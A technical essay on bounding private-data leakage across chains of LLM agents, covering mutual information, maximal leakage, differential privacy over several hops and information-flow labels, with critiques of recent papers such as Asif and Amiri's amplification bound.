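Composition is harder to catch because whether a message leaks a private fact depends on what else the recipient knows. In the insurer example, the last agent the wellness company asks completes the deduction. If that is the catalogue agent, its checker would have to refuse to say what item 82 is, even though anyone could look it up. The wellness company might also already have the catalogue, and then the insurer's agents would never see the last question. And if the orders agent answers today, it can't take the answer back when another agent supplies the missing name next month.

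More context helps a checker only if the checker can use it. Given a list of risky combinations and the asker's past questions, GPT-5 protected 92.1% of secrets in Patil and colleagues' test, while Qwen3-32B protected 29.8%. A bargaining agent poses a different problem, because it has to make offers to negotiate. Each offer may be proper on its own, so a checker would have to judge how much the whole sequence of offers has already revealed. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) gives a mathematical bound on how much agents working in sequence can reveal together when each output is safe on its own.

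## Bounds on how much a chain can reveal

Bounding leakage requires a measure of how much a message reveals. Information theorists use mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another.

### Measuring a leak in bits

Suppose half of a clinic's patients take an antidepressant, and an outside company wants to know whether one particular patient does. Before it sees any message, the company faces a fair coin toss, which is one bit of uncertainty. A message that always gives the true answer removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A message unconnected to the answer reveals 0 bits. For a message that is right 90% of the time, one subtracts the uncertainty that remains:

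> I(S; M) = 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits

Here S is the secret and M is the message. The function h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) gives the uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact with probability p.

Mutual information counts hints, such as a query about spinal physiotherapy, as well as plain statements.

Because the measure is an average, it can be small even when the disclosure is complete. If one patient in 1,000 has a certain disease, the uncertainty about each patient is only h(0.001) ≈ 0.011 bits, so a list naming exactly the patients who have it reveals no more than 0.011 bits per patient. A seemingly strict limit of 0.1 bits would therefore allow the clinic to publish the list.

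The basic result about chains is the data-processing inequality. If a later agent sees a secret only through an earlier message, it can't learn more about the secret than that message held:

> If S → M₁ → M₂, then I(S; M₂) ≤ I(S; M₁)

The arrows mean that M₂ depends on S only through M₁. In the physiotherapy booking, if the eligibility service's only source is the insurance-checking agent's query, the service cannot extract more information about the diagnosis than the query contains, however capable its model is.

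*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses the same inequality to argue against dividing work among agents. An agent can't recover what the previous one left out of its summary, so a single agent with the full context always has at least as much information about the right answer. The same loss that lowers accuracy also protects a secret, because it limits what later agents can learn about it.

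The length of a message also limits how much it can reveal, but this limit is too high to protect most private information. *Beyond tokens* (2026) puts the maximum at about 15–17 bits per token, the unit of text that a model writes. A 100-token message could therefore carry up to about 1,500–1,700 bits, far more than a diagnosis needs. Even this limit doesn't apply to some experimental systems, which pass a model's internal numerical state instead of words.

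### How retelling shrinks information

The data-processing inequality rules out any growth in information along a chain but doesn't guarantee a loss, since an agent that copies a message perfectly passes on everything in it. If each hop adds noise, the information shrinks, or contracts. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) survey ways to calculate this contraction in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*. If an agent reports a yes-or-no fact wrongly with probability δ, its message keeps at most (1 − 2δ)² of the information the agent received. With one error in ten, that limit is 64%, and the limits for successive hops multiply.

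| Hops | Chance that the last message is right | Information about the secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| 3 | 76% | 0.20 bits |
| 4 | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 bits |

Agents more often omit a fact than reverse it. If an agent passes a fact on with probability *r* and otherwise says nothing, the factor is exactly *r*. This roughly fits the Llama chain in MAMA, where about half the recoverable items survived each extra hop. But when facts are lost through omission, any fact that arrives is fully legible. At *r* = 0.5, four further hops reduce average leakage to a sixteenth, which can mean that one patient in sixteen is completely exposed and the others not at all.

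The factor for a language model depends on the model and its instructions, so one cannot assume a particular value. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) treated a summarising model as a noisy channel and estimated the mutual information between documents and their summaries. Larger models preserved more of this information in fewer words. A Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token as the version with 1.5 billion. On a set of synthetic clinical reports, the largest Qwen and Gemma models reached the highest mutual information that the estimator could register.

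That ceiling is the logarithm of the number of documents compared, or about 4.3 bits for 20 patient histories. At the ceiling, a reader could tell which of the 20 patients a summary describes. The summary may reveal much more, but the estimator wouldn't measure it. So the study shows that better models contract less, but not how much private detail they keep.

Instructions also affect how quickly a message changes along a chain. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an experiment in which 15 agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without that instruction, the meaning drifted significantly faster. Results on faithful relays are mixed. Zeng cites a study by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy collapsed within five stages of a delegated pipeline, but Zeng's own agents kept nearly every fact over six hops.

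Information that agents leave out of their messages also isn't removed from the system. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), all six models tested lost information when an agent described its experience to a successor. But an agent that could read the original record while writing the note recovered most of the lost information. A clinic that keeps such a record can't rely on its agents' poor summaries to protect privacy.

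Repeated requests undo contraction as well. Suppose each reply keeps at most a fraction η of the information. Polyanskiy and Wu show that *n* replies together keep at most:

> 1 − (1 − η)^n

This holds even if the sender adapts each reply to the earlier ones. With η = 0.5, the limit is 50% for one reply and 97% for five. The same formula applies when *n* agents each independently retell the information to one reader, which is one reason a densely connected group offers less protection than a chain.

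### Asif and Amiri's bound

So far, only the first agent has known the one secret in the chain. In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Amiri consider a chain in which every agent has its own secret. Agent *i* receives the previous agent's output, adds its secret Sᵢ and some public input, and writes an output Oᵢ. An adversary sees only the last output, Oₙ.

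Each agent has a local limit: its output may reveal at most eᵢ bits about its own secret. The secrets are independent of one another, and earlier secrets can influence later outputs only through the messages. Under these assumptions, Asif and Amiri prove that:

> I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) ≤ 2^(n−1) e₁ + 2^(n−2) e₂ + … + 2 eₙ₋₁ + eₙ

If every agent has the same limit *e*, the total is (2^n − 1)e, so each extra agent slightly more than doubles it. The paper calls this an amplification effect and concludes that local limits can't control the leakage of a long chain.

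The proof has four steps:

1. Split the total into one term per secret. The term for Sᵢ is what the final output reveals about it to someone who already knows S₁ to Sᵢ₋₁.
2. Replace the final output with Oᵢ. By the data-processing inequality, later agents can't reveal more about Sᵢ than Oᵢ did. Call the resulting quantity Lᵢ.
3. Compare Lᵢ with the local limit eᵢ. It can be larger, because knowing the earlier secrets may help someone interpret Oᵢ. Asif and Amiri show that the excess is at most what the incoming message, Oᵢ₋₁, revealed about those earlier secrets.
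4. Bound that amount by L₁ + … + Lᵢ₋₁. Each new term is then at most eᵢ plus the sum of all the terms before it, so the running total can double at every agent.

The doubling comes from the third step. The exact excess is a difference between two quantities:

> I(S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁; Oᵢ | Sᵢ) − I(S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁; Oᵢ)

The vertical bar means "given". Asif and Amiri drop the subtracted quantity, which is what Oᵢ reveals about the earlier secrets on its own. This still gives a valid upper bound, but the bound can be very loose. When an agent forwards what it received and adds something about its own secret, the two quantities are equal and the excess is zero.

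### The same assumptions give a plain sum

The following argument is not in their paper. It starts by separating the last agent's secret from all the others:

> I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) = I(Oₙ; Sₙ) + I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁ | Sₙ)

The local limit makes I(Oₙ; Sₙ) at most eₙ. For the remaining term, suppose someone knows Sₙ. The earlier secrets can still reach Oₙ only through the incoming message, so by the data-processing inequality, Oₙ reveals no more about them than Oₙ₋₁ does. And because Sₙ is independent of everything that happened earlier in the chain, knowing it doesn't help anyone interpret Oₙ₋₁. Therefore:

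> I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) ≤ eₙ + I(Oₙ₋₁; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

The last term is the original problem with one agent fewer. Repeating the argument back to the first agent gives:

> I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

This requires no assumptions beyond Asif and Amiri's, since their third step uses the same independence and data-processing argument. The table compares the two bounds when each agent may reveal 0.1 bits about its secret.

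| Agents | Asif and Amiri's bound | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 bits | 0.2 bits |
| 3 | 0.7 bits | 0.3 bits |
| 5 | 3.1 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 10 | 102.3 bits | 1.0 bit |

If the ten secrets are yes-or-no facts, they contain only 10 bits in total, so a limit of 102.3 bits does not constrain the leakage. The looseness of Asif and Amiri's formula is clearest when only the first agent has a secret. In a chain of five, the formula allows 1.6 bits of leakage, while the data-processing inequality alone limits it to the 0.1 bits in the first message.

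The plain sum can't be improved in general. Suppose five agents each forward everything they received and add a report about their own yes-or-no secret. If each report is right about 68% of the time, it reveals 0.1 bits. The final output contains all five reports, so it reveals 0.5 bits.

Asif and Amiri's theorem is still true, but its exponential factor comes from a loose proof and isn't evidence that leaks amplify. This also weakens their conclusion that early leaks dominate and early agents need the strictest control, which they base on their formula giving the first agent's limit the greatest weight. In the plain sum, every agent's limit counts equally. There may be other reasons to protect the start of a chain, such as the number of agents that handle the data afterwards.

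### When two agents share a key

The assumptions are a much bigger problem for local limits than the doubling is. Suppose agent 1 has a secret bit, and both agents share a random key bit. Agent 1 combines the secret and the key with XOR, which gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Agent 2 then XORs the result with the key and recovers the secret.

| Agent 1's secret | Shared key | Agent 1's output | Agent 2's output |
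|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Agent 1's output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever its secret is, so it reveals nothing about the secret. Agent 2's secret is the key, and its output reveals nothing about the key. Each agent satisfies a local limit of zero, and both bounds give a total of zero, yet the last output is agent 1's secret.

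The secret and the key are independent, so the independence assumption holds. The assumption that the message is the only link between the agents fails, because the key reached agent 2 by another route. If the key were instead counted as part of agent 1's secret, agent 1's output would reveal one bit about the secret and key together. The local check would then detect some leakage, but the two agents' secrets would no longer be independent.

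Clinics commonly use pseudonym tables as keys like this. Suppose the scheduling agent writes that "patient 83" has a slipped disc, where 83 is a random number. Without the table that matches numbers to names, the message doesn't reveal who the patient is. But the insurance-checking agent has the table, because it needs the name for its query. If it puts the name and the diagnosis together, the last message reveals who has the slipped disc, even though a check of the scheduling agent's message alone would have found nothing wrong.

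Shared memory breaks the assumption even more directly. If both agents can read the original conversation, the insurance-checking agent can learn the diagnosis without receiving a message. The bounds therefore don't apply to frameworks that give every agent a common record, such as LangGraph as Ogundoyin and Ikram configured it. A developer could treat the record as one of the messages, but everything in it would then count towards the limit.

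The theorem also covers only someone who sees just the final output. In another example that is not in the paper, agent 1 sends a random bit unrelated to any secret, and agent 2 XORs it with its own secret and publishes the result. Every assumption holds, and each output reveals nothing about any secret by itself. But an engineer who reads both messages in a log can recover agent 2's secret, and so can agent 1 if it sees the final output.

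Changing the local limit would fix this. Instead of asking what an output reveals about an agent's secret on its own, one can ask what it reveals to someone who already has the message that the agent received. If the links between agents satisfy the same assumptions, these amounts add up exactly to what a reader of every message learns:

> I(O₁, …, Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) = I(O₁; S₁) + I(O₂; S₂ | O₁) + … + I(Oₙ; Sₙ | Oₙ₋₁)

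In the example, agent 2's output would count as a full bit, so a limit of zero would forbid it. This is the better limit for systems that keep logs, although it still doesn't protect against a shared key.

### What the experiments measured

Asif and Amiri also trained agents to leak less. They built chains of two to five small models, each with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, and gave each agent a role such as interpreting the input or reasoning about the task. During training, they penalised each agent according to an estimate of how much its output revealed about its own secret. The table shows the results for LLaMA-7B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Each cell gives the result without the penalty, then with it.

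| Agents | Average information about own secret | Secrets an adversary failed to infer | Harmless questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 / 0.06 | 42% / 81% | 95% / 89% |
| 3 | 0.70 / 0.08 | 33% / 78% | 93% / 87% |
| 4 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 26% / 74% | 90% / 84% |
| 5 | 1.05 / 0.14 | 21% / 70% | 87% / 81% |

The information is measured in nats, which use natural logarithms, so 1.05 nats is about 1.5 bits. The penalty clearly reduced this information at every length, but it also lowered the share of correct answers by about six percentage points.

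Asif and Amiri take the rise from 0.49 to 1.05 as confirmation of their theorem, but these figures are averages of how much each agent's output reveals about that agent's own secret. The theorem takes those individual amounts as given and bounds how much the final output reveals about all the secrets together, which the experiment doesn't report. The average could rise without any information accumulating from one agent to the next, and the final output could reveal very little even if the average were high.

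The agents' roles may also explain the rise, since the longer chains include different jobs as well as more agents. The fourth agent rewrites text to remove private information, and the fifth checks compliance. Both are supposed to protect privacy, yet the average still went up when they were added.

The "secrets" in MedQA include numerical representations of private prompts, internal routing states and indicators of an agent's policy, but not patient data. The tests on PrivacyLens, a benchmark based on contextual integrity, are closer to the booking because the secrets there include the data subject, the recipient and the transmission principle. The penalty cut the leakage rate among helpful actions from 61% to 25% with two Qwen-2B agents, and from 73% to 34% with four. These reductions are useful, but many leaks remain.

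The estimates can't certify that an agent meets a local limit, because the theorem needs an upper bound on the mutual information and the estimates are, in principle, lower bounds. They use a small neural network, called a critic, to detect a statistical connection between outputs and secrets. A low score might mean that the agent reveals little or that the critic missed what it reveals, and the agents were trained to lower that score. The adversary's success rate is better evidence because it comes from an actual attempt to infer the secret, though a stronger adversary might do better.

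Training also requires control over every model in the chain. A clinic might retrain its own two agents, but it can't retrain the patient's assistant or the eligibility service.

### Maximal leakage

A different measure avoids the trouble with averages. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, imagine an adversary who wants to guess something about a secret and can check whether the guess is right. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which a message can raise the chance of success, whatever the adversary wants to guess. The formula is surprisingly simple:

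> L(S → M) = log₂ Σₘ maxₛ P(m | s)

The leakage is the base-2 logarithm of a sum over all possible messages, in which each message *m* contributes its probability under the secret value *s* that makes it most likely. For a yes-or-no message that is right 90% of the time, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. The message therefore raises the chance of guessing the secret correctly by a factor of 1.8, from 50% to 90%. The leakage is log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits, while the mutual information is only 0.53 bits.

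A message with a maximal leakage of 1 bit can at most double an adversary's chance of guessing the patient's diagnosis, for example from 10% to 20%. The designer can calculate maximal leakage without knowing how common each diagnosis is, because the formula depends only on which values are possible. For the list of patients with a rare disease, maximal leakage is 1 bit per patient, the highest possible value for a yes-or-no fact, compared with 0.011 bits for mutual information.

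Issa and colleagues show how badly the two measures can disagree, with an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith. Applied to a 64-bit identifier, it compares two ways of leaking:

| What the message contains | Mutual information | Chance of guessing the whole identifier | Maximal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole identifier in one case out of eight, otherwise just "1" | 8.2 bits | At least 1 in 8 | About 61 bits |
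| Always the first nine bits | 9 bits | About 1 in 36 quadrillion | 9 bits |

The occasional full copy is slightly safer when measured by mutual information, but anyone trying to protect the identifier would consider it less safe. An agent that usually omits an insurer number from its summary but sometimes copies it in full matches the case in the first row, so an average over many runs would make it look safer than it is.

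Maximal leakage also obeys the data-processing inequality. If two messages depend on a secret but are otherwise independent, together they leak at most the sum of what each leaks. But maximal leakage is hard to estimate from examples. The number of samples required grows without limit as the probability of the secret's least likely value approaches zero. It also grows with the number of possible messages, which is extremely large for a model writing free text.

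A designer can bound leakage without estimating it by limiting the set of messages an agent can send. Maximal leakage never exceeds the logarithm of the number of possible messages, so a reply that can only be "covered" or "not covered" leaks at most 1 bit, and ten such replies leak at most 10 bits, however the model behind them behaves. This assumes that the reader sees only the replies and not, for example, how long each one took.

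Coarse answers can also protect a secret better than noisy ones. If a secret number could be anything, adding ordinary bell-curve noise leaves maximal leakage infinite, because values that are far enough apart remain easy to distinguish. Issa and colleagues found that, when hiding the timing of messages on a network, releasing them in batches leaked a quarter less than delaying each one at random with the same average wait. In the booking, "afternoons only" is a coarse answer.

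### Several routes to one reader

Data often reaches the same company by more than one route, and the copies may share an origin. In *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks*, Makur and Singh (2025) bound how much an observer can learn about a secret from several points in a network, using only the properties of the individual links. They remove one agent at a time and calculate how much its message could have added. The bound subtracts a correction for cases in which the agent's incoming messages would have been the same whatever the secret was, because the agent then has no information about the secret to pass on.

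Suppose a messaging company receives a yes-or-no fact about the patient directly from the scheduling agent, and again from a reminder agent that heard it from the scheduling agent. Each of the three links is right 70% of the time, and the errors are independent. The possible calculations give different limits on what the company learns:

| Method | Limit on maximal leakage |
|---|---|
| Add the leakage of the two links that end at the company | 0.97 bits |
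| Makur and Singh's bound | 0.78 bits |
| Add the leakage of the two complete routes | 0.70 bits |
| Exact calculation | 0.49 bits |

Makur and Singh's method improves on adding up the leakage of each link, as they claim. But in this example, a designer who can calculate the leakage of the whole two-hop route gets a better bound by adding it to the leakage of the direct route. The exact leakage is the same as for the direct message alone, because the second-hand copy is too unreliable to change the company's best guess. Makur and Singh's bound is more useful for a large network, where someone may know each link but find the combined routes too complicated to calculate.

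The method requires a network without loops, so a conversation in which agents reply to each other must be laid out round by round. It also requires a finite set of possible values and a condition on the links. For each possible message, the condition uses the second-highest probability that any input value gives it, counting ties separately, and these probabilities must add up to at most 1. Even an ordinary agent can fail this condition. If an agent sorts six diagnoses into "covered" and "not covered", with three in each group, the sum is 2. The agent's leakage is still easy to calculate directly, at exactly 1 bit, but Makur and Singh's theorem doesn't cover a network that contains it. They relax the condition only for inputs with four possible values.

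## Differential privacy over several hops

Most of these bounds require an estimate of how much an agent's messages reveal, which is difficult to make when a model writes free text. Differential privacy avoids this estimate because software adds a known amount of random noise to the data before sending it, and the noise determines the limit on how much the data can reveal. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced the idea in 2006 for publishing statistics from databases.

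### A noisy answer about one patient

A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's entry, every set of outputs S satisfies:

> P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S)

At ε = 0, the person's entry has no effect on the output. Theorists have suggested values of ε such as 0.1, while practitioners often use 1 to 8. Unlike a limit on mutual information, differential privacy covers every possible output, so an agent can't satisfy it by usually revealing nothing and occasionally revealing everything.

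The patient's assistant can add the noise itself if it doesn't trust the recipient. The database then has one entry, and the rule must hold for any two values of that entry. Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, call this the local model.

Suppose an agent asks whether the patient takes an antidepressant. Under a method called randomised response, her assistant gives the true answer with this probability, and the false one otherwise:

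> e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 0.5, the answer is true 62% of the time. A "yes" is about 1.65 (e^0.5) times as likely if she takes the drug as if she doesn't. After a "yes", someone who thought there was a 50% chance that she takes it should raise that to 62%, and someone who started at 10% should move to about 15%.

### Forwarding an answer and asking again

Two rules determine how the privacy guarantee changes over several hops. Under the post-processing rule, nothing anyone does to a protected output weakens the guarantee, as long as they don't use the raw data again. Under sequential composition, the epsilons of fresh releases about the same person add up. The noise in each release is independent, so the probability ratios multiply. For two releases with an epsilon of 0.5 each, e^0.5 × e^0.5 = e^1, so the combined epsilon is 1.

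If the assistant answers once and five agents forward the answer, the last agent receives an answer that is true 62% of the time, and ε is still 0.5. The five agents can't learn more by comparing their copies, because the copies are identical. A more capable model can't extract more from the answer either.

If five agents each ask the assistant and get a freshly randomised answer, the total is 2.5. Someone who collects the answers and goes with the majority is right about 72% of the time. About one time in ten, all five answers agree, and then they are right with 92% probability if the chance was even beforehand. More answers make the majority more reliable:

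| Fresh answers | Total epsilon | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 15 | 7.5 | 84% |
| 51 | 25.5 | 96% |

The length of a chain doesn't affect the privacy guarantee if the assistant adds the noise before the first hop and later agents have only the noisy answer. If the orchestration framework also gives them the original conversation as shared state, the guarantee no longer protects the original answer. The same is true if a log records whether the assistant flipped the answer, because anyone who reads the log can then recover the original.

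Composition also requires someone to add up the epsilons. Five agents could each respect a limit of 0.5 without knowing that the total had reached 2.5. Lahjouji and Colaco consider tracking this total the main difficulty for agents, since one session can involve many queries and the budget has to cover all of them. When the agents belong to different organisations, nobody sees every query. A shared ledger could solve this, but it would record who had asked about the patient's medication.

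*CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) keeps a running score of the personal data in a conversation with an outside model, although it doesn't use differential privacy. Each type of data has a weight, such as 0.60 for a name and 0.85 for a medical condition, and the weights grow as more types appear together. When the score crosses a threshold, the software replaces personal details throughout the conversation history with pseudonyms, but the outside company has already received the real details in earlier messages. The score also counts types of data rather than individual facts, so a second diagnosis doesn't raise it. It may be useful as a warning, but it doesn't limit what a reader can infer.

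### Why a booking needs exact data

Noise does not suit most delegated tasks because the recipient needs the fact that the noise hides. The clinic has to book the right person at the right time, and a randomly altered name or hour would ruin the appointment. Even a yes-or-no reply about insurance cover has to be reliable. For randomised response to be right 99% of the time, ε must be about 4.6, which lets one answer change a reader's odds by a factor of 99.

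In free text, it is also hard to decide what to randomise. *PIMENTO* (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) points out that a sensitive fact may span several sentences, appear as a paraphrase or emerge only from a combination of individually harmless details. Text has no obvious unit for one person's data, so many methods protect a smaller unit, such as a token.

*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies differential privacy to each character of a prompt. Software on the user's side perturbs the characters with a version of randomised response, and a language model then tries to restore the text. The restoration is post-processing, so it can't weaken the privacy guarantee. The models restored ordinary words much more often than sensitive terms, which they restored about as rarely as random words.

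The guarantee is much weaker for a whole word than for a single character. With 26 letters and a space, keeping each character with 90% probability requires an ε of about 5.5. Over the ten letters of "sertraline", an antidepressant, that adds up to about 55. The method also relies on sensitive words being harder to guess than ordinary ones, but in a request for physiotherapy, a model might easily restore "slipped disc" from the surrounding text.

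Privacy budgets are hard to add up when methods measure epsilon in different units. Some count it per token, some per editing operation and some per value. *Profile-DP* (2026), which splits a total budget across the attributes in a user's profile, had to convert between these units to compare its method with others. If two agents in a chain count epsilon differently, adding the values they report may give a meaningless total.

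Adding noise also doesn't account for who receives the data. The clinic's scheduling agent should have the exact diagnosis, but the eligibility service shouldn't have it at all. A noisy diagnosis is too inaccurate for the clinic and still gives the service information it doesn't need.

### Counts and numeric fields

Differential privacy works much better when the recipient wants a statistic about many people. Suppose a health authority asks how many of the clinic's 1,000 patients take antidepressants. One patient can change the count by at most one, so the clinic only has to add enough noise to hide a difference of one. With the standard method and ε = 0.5, the published count is off by two patients on average. The authority can pass that count through any number of agents without further loss of privacy.

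If the patients don't trust the clinic, each can use randomised response instead. The authority knows how often the answers are false, so it can correct for this and estimate the share of patients who take the drug. At ε = 0.5, the typical error is about six percentage points, compared with a fraction of a point when the clinic does the counting.

Some numbers about one person are also useful when they are only approximately right. Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Prϵϵmpt*, built a tool that cleans a prompt on the user's device before an outside model receives it. It encrypts names and card numbers into others of the same format, and adds noise to values such as ages and salaries. For the noisy values it uses metric local differential privacy, in which the limit depends on the distance *d* between two possible values:

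> P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × P(M(x′) ∈ S)

If ε is 0.1 per year of age, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of about 1.1 for patients one year apart, and by a factor of about 55 for patients 40 years apart. The recipient can barely distinguish 46 from 47, but may well distinguish a young patient from an old one. A rough age is often enough for a useful reply. In the tests that involved retrieving facts from documents, the outside model answered every question correctly using the cleaned prompts.

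The tool would do little for the antidepressant note, since Roy Chowdhury and colleagues exclude facts that come from the meaning of the text. It also keeps no record between sessions, partly to respect people's right to have their data deleted. Each session has its own budget, so sending the same salary in five prompts produces five noisy versions that a recipient can average.

*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with RootGuard, which adds noise to each private number once, stores the result and uses it for every later request. If a service asks for the patient's body mass index, RootGuard calculates it from her noisy height and weight. By the post-processing rule, neither repeated requests nor new formulas increase the privacy loss.

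Adding fresh noise to a calculated value can protect the original value less than expected. For a number *x* between 1 and 100, a small change near 1 makes a large difference to 1/*x*. Anshumaan and colleagues show that a noisy 1/*x* can distinguish nearby values of *x* up to about 100 times as strongly as its epsilon suggests.

The RootGuard evaluation used eight medical formulas and data from a US health survey. An attacker tried to estimate patients' true values from repeated queries. When the software added fresh noise to each query, the attacker's average error fell from 10.2% after one query to 3.2% after 16. When it added the same amount of noise only once, the error stayed at 13.2%.

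These tests used an ε of 0.1 for each step on a scale of 1,000 steps. For two patients whose values differ by a tenth of the scale, the guarantee allows the probability of a given output to differ by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. This paper and the *Prϵϵmpt* paper also state a theorem that bounds an attacker's advantage in telling two inputs apart. The bound is never below 1, which is the maximum advantage by definition, so the theorem doesn't limit the attacker. The metric guarantee for each number still holds.

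Anshumaan and colleagues also report that longer interactions make RootGuard more accurate while its privacy stays constant, but these two results come from different experiments. In the accuracy test, more turns meant a larger total privacy budget and so less noise, which would also help an attacker. In the attack test, the noise stayed fixed. RootGuard's average error in the accuracy test was 7.8%, compared with 20.3% for fresh noise, but one formula for insulin resistance still put at least 19% of patients in the wrong risk class.

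The accuracy results were similar in 21,600 sessions with an agent running on GPT-5.4 nano. RootGuard suits a chain in which every request for a number goes through the patient's assistant. If the clinic already has her exact test results from a hospital, noise added by the assistant can't protect them. The evaluation covered only numeric fields and one user at a time, and it assumed that software could identify every sensitive value.

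### How noise relates to privacy norms

Benthall and Cummings describe differential privacy as descriptive and contextual integrity as normative. Differential privacy measures how much a flow reveals about a person, regardless of whether the recipient should have the information. Contextual integrity can be used to judge a flow inappropriate, but it offers no method for limiting what the flow reveals.

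To connect them, Benthall and Cummings add a "transmission property" to Nissenbaum's five parameters, which describes what an algorithm does to the information on the way. One example is randomised response at ε = 1/2, as in the antidepressant example. The transmission principle might still be "with the patient's consent", since even a noisy answer can go to someone who should have received none.

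The case study is the US census, which must publish accurate population counts without identifying anyone. Until 2020, the Census Bureau protected people by swapping some records between places. It then switched to differential privacy. The original five parameters describe both methods identically, even though researchers had found that swapping left most Americans identifiable. The added parameter distinguishes the two methods. It should include the value of epsilon, because the same flow may be acceptable at one value and improper at another.

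Benthall and Cummings hope that the norms of each setting will help people choose epsilon, but leave the values to future work. They admit that people have hardly formed expectations about differential privacy, partly because many don't understand it. For a chain, their most useful suggestion is that the description of a flow should state whether epsilon covers several computations together. An agent that receives "ε = 0.5" could then tell whether another query would exceed the agreed total.

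The next agent also needs to be told that the answer is noisy. If the assistant's "yes" reaches the insurance-checking agent as a plain statement that the patient takes an antidepressant, that agent may record it as a fact. Post-processing protects her privacy but does not prevent this error. At ε = 0.5, a "yes" would be false 38% of the time if the prior probability that she takes one was 50%, and about 85% of the time if it was 10%. Hedges disappeared within a few steps in Ghafouri and Ferrara's relays, so there is a realistic risk that a warning about the noise would be lost too.

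### Combining different guarantees

One run may involve several kinds of protection. An agent might query a database under a privacy budget, pass an access check to read a file, and use encrypted retrieval so that the company storing the documents can't see which one it fetched. In their June 2026 survey, Lahjouji and Colaco found no framework that combines these into one guarantee for the whole run. The protections don't share a unit. An access check gives a yes or no, a privacy budget is a number, and encrypted retrieval hides a request from one company. If an access check lets an agent read the exact diagnosis, a small epsilon on an earlier query does little to protect it.

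PIMENTO, from September 2026, is a partial attempt. It converts an organisation's text into a database and uses a language model to translate the privacy policy into stored queries that return only permitted records. Ordinary database software then enforces the policy. PIMENTO adds noise to counts that also include records the policy doesn't permit.

In Sadia and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.6 Luna, PIMENTO revealed prohibited information in 0.0% of responses under policies about health data, 2.1% for consumer data and 1.3% for children's data. When the model had the policy and had to enforce it itself, the rates were 18.0–52.3%. All of PIMENTO's leaks came from errors in translating the policy, and correct translations eliminated them.

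The epsilons still add up. In a separate test of how well PIMENTO writes database queries, Sadia and colleagues used an epsilon of 1.6 for a synthetic copy of the database, which the software can reuse without adding to the total, and 1.0 for each answer. Ten answers at those settings would bring the total epsilon to 11.6.

PIMENTO also links the two theories directly through what Sadia and colleagues call contextual differential privacy. It treats the records a recipient is allowed to see as public, so the noise has to protect only the others. When the researchers authorised 90% of the main records, the average noise fell by 11–56%, depending on the dataset. They created these authorisations artificially because the policies in their tests didn't produce such cases.

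PIMENTO covers one organisation answering questions from its own data, and its combined guarantee can fail at the next hop. Suppose a doctor may see every patient's record. Contextual differential privacy then requires no noise, so she can receive an exact count of patients with HIV. If her agent forwards the count to a budget analyst who may see none of those records, the patients have no protection against the analyst. The post-processing rule still holds, but the original guarantee covered only what the doctor could learn. To protect the patients, PIMENTO would have to know who the least authorised person anywhere down the chain was before releasing the count, and choose the noise for that person.

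## Labels that travel with the data

PIMENTO has to set its noise before an answer leaves the database, when nobody knows where the answer will end up. Information-flow control attaches the restriction to the data itself, so software can check it again at every later exit. Each value carries a label, a machine-readable tag listing who may receive it. Anything computed from several values inherits the strictest combination of their labels. Before a message or tool call goes out, the software checks whether its label allows the recipient and blocks it if not.

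Computer scientists worked out this scheme for ordinary programs in the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapt it to language models. In one of their versions, a label is the set of people who may read something. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both:

> {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

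The symbol ∩, for intersection, keeps only the names that appear in both sets.

### The booking with labels

In the physiotherapy booking, the patient's assistant could attach these labels:

| Field | Who may receive it from the assistant, directly or indirectly |
|---|---|
| Name | Scheduling agent, insurance-checking agent, eligibility service |
| Insurer number | Scheduling agent, insurance-checking agent, eligibility service |
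| Free times | Scheduling agent |
| Diagnosis | Scheduling agent, insurance-checking agent |
| Private note | Nobody |

If the insurance-checking agent puts "slipped disc" in its query to the eligibility service, the query inherits the diagnosis's label and the software blocks it. The software would also block a query reworded to say "spinal physiotherapy", because it checks where the text came from, not what it says.

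Unfortunately, so would a query with only the name and insurer number. Anything a model writes after reading the diagnosis might depend on it. The software can't tell which parts of the context influenced which words, so it gives every output the combined label of everything the model has read.

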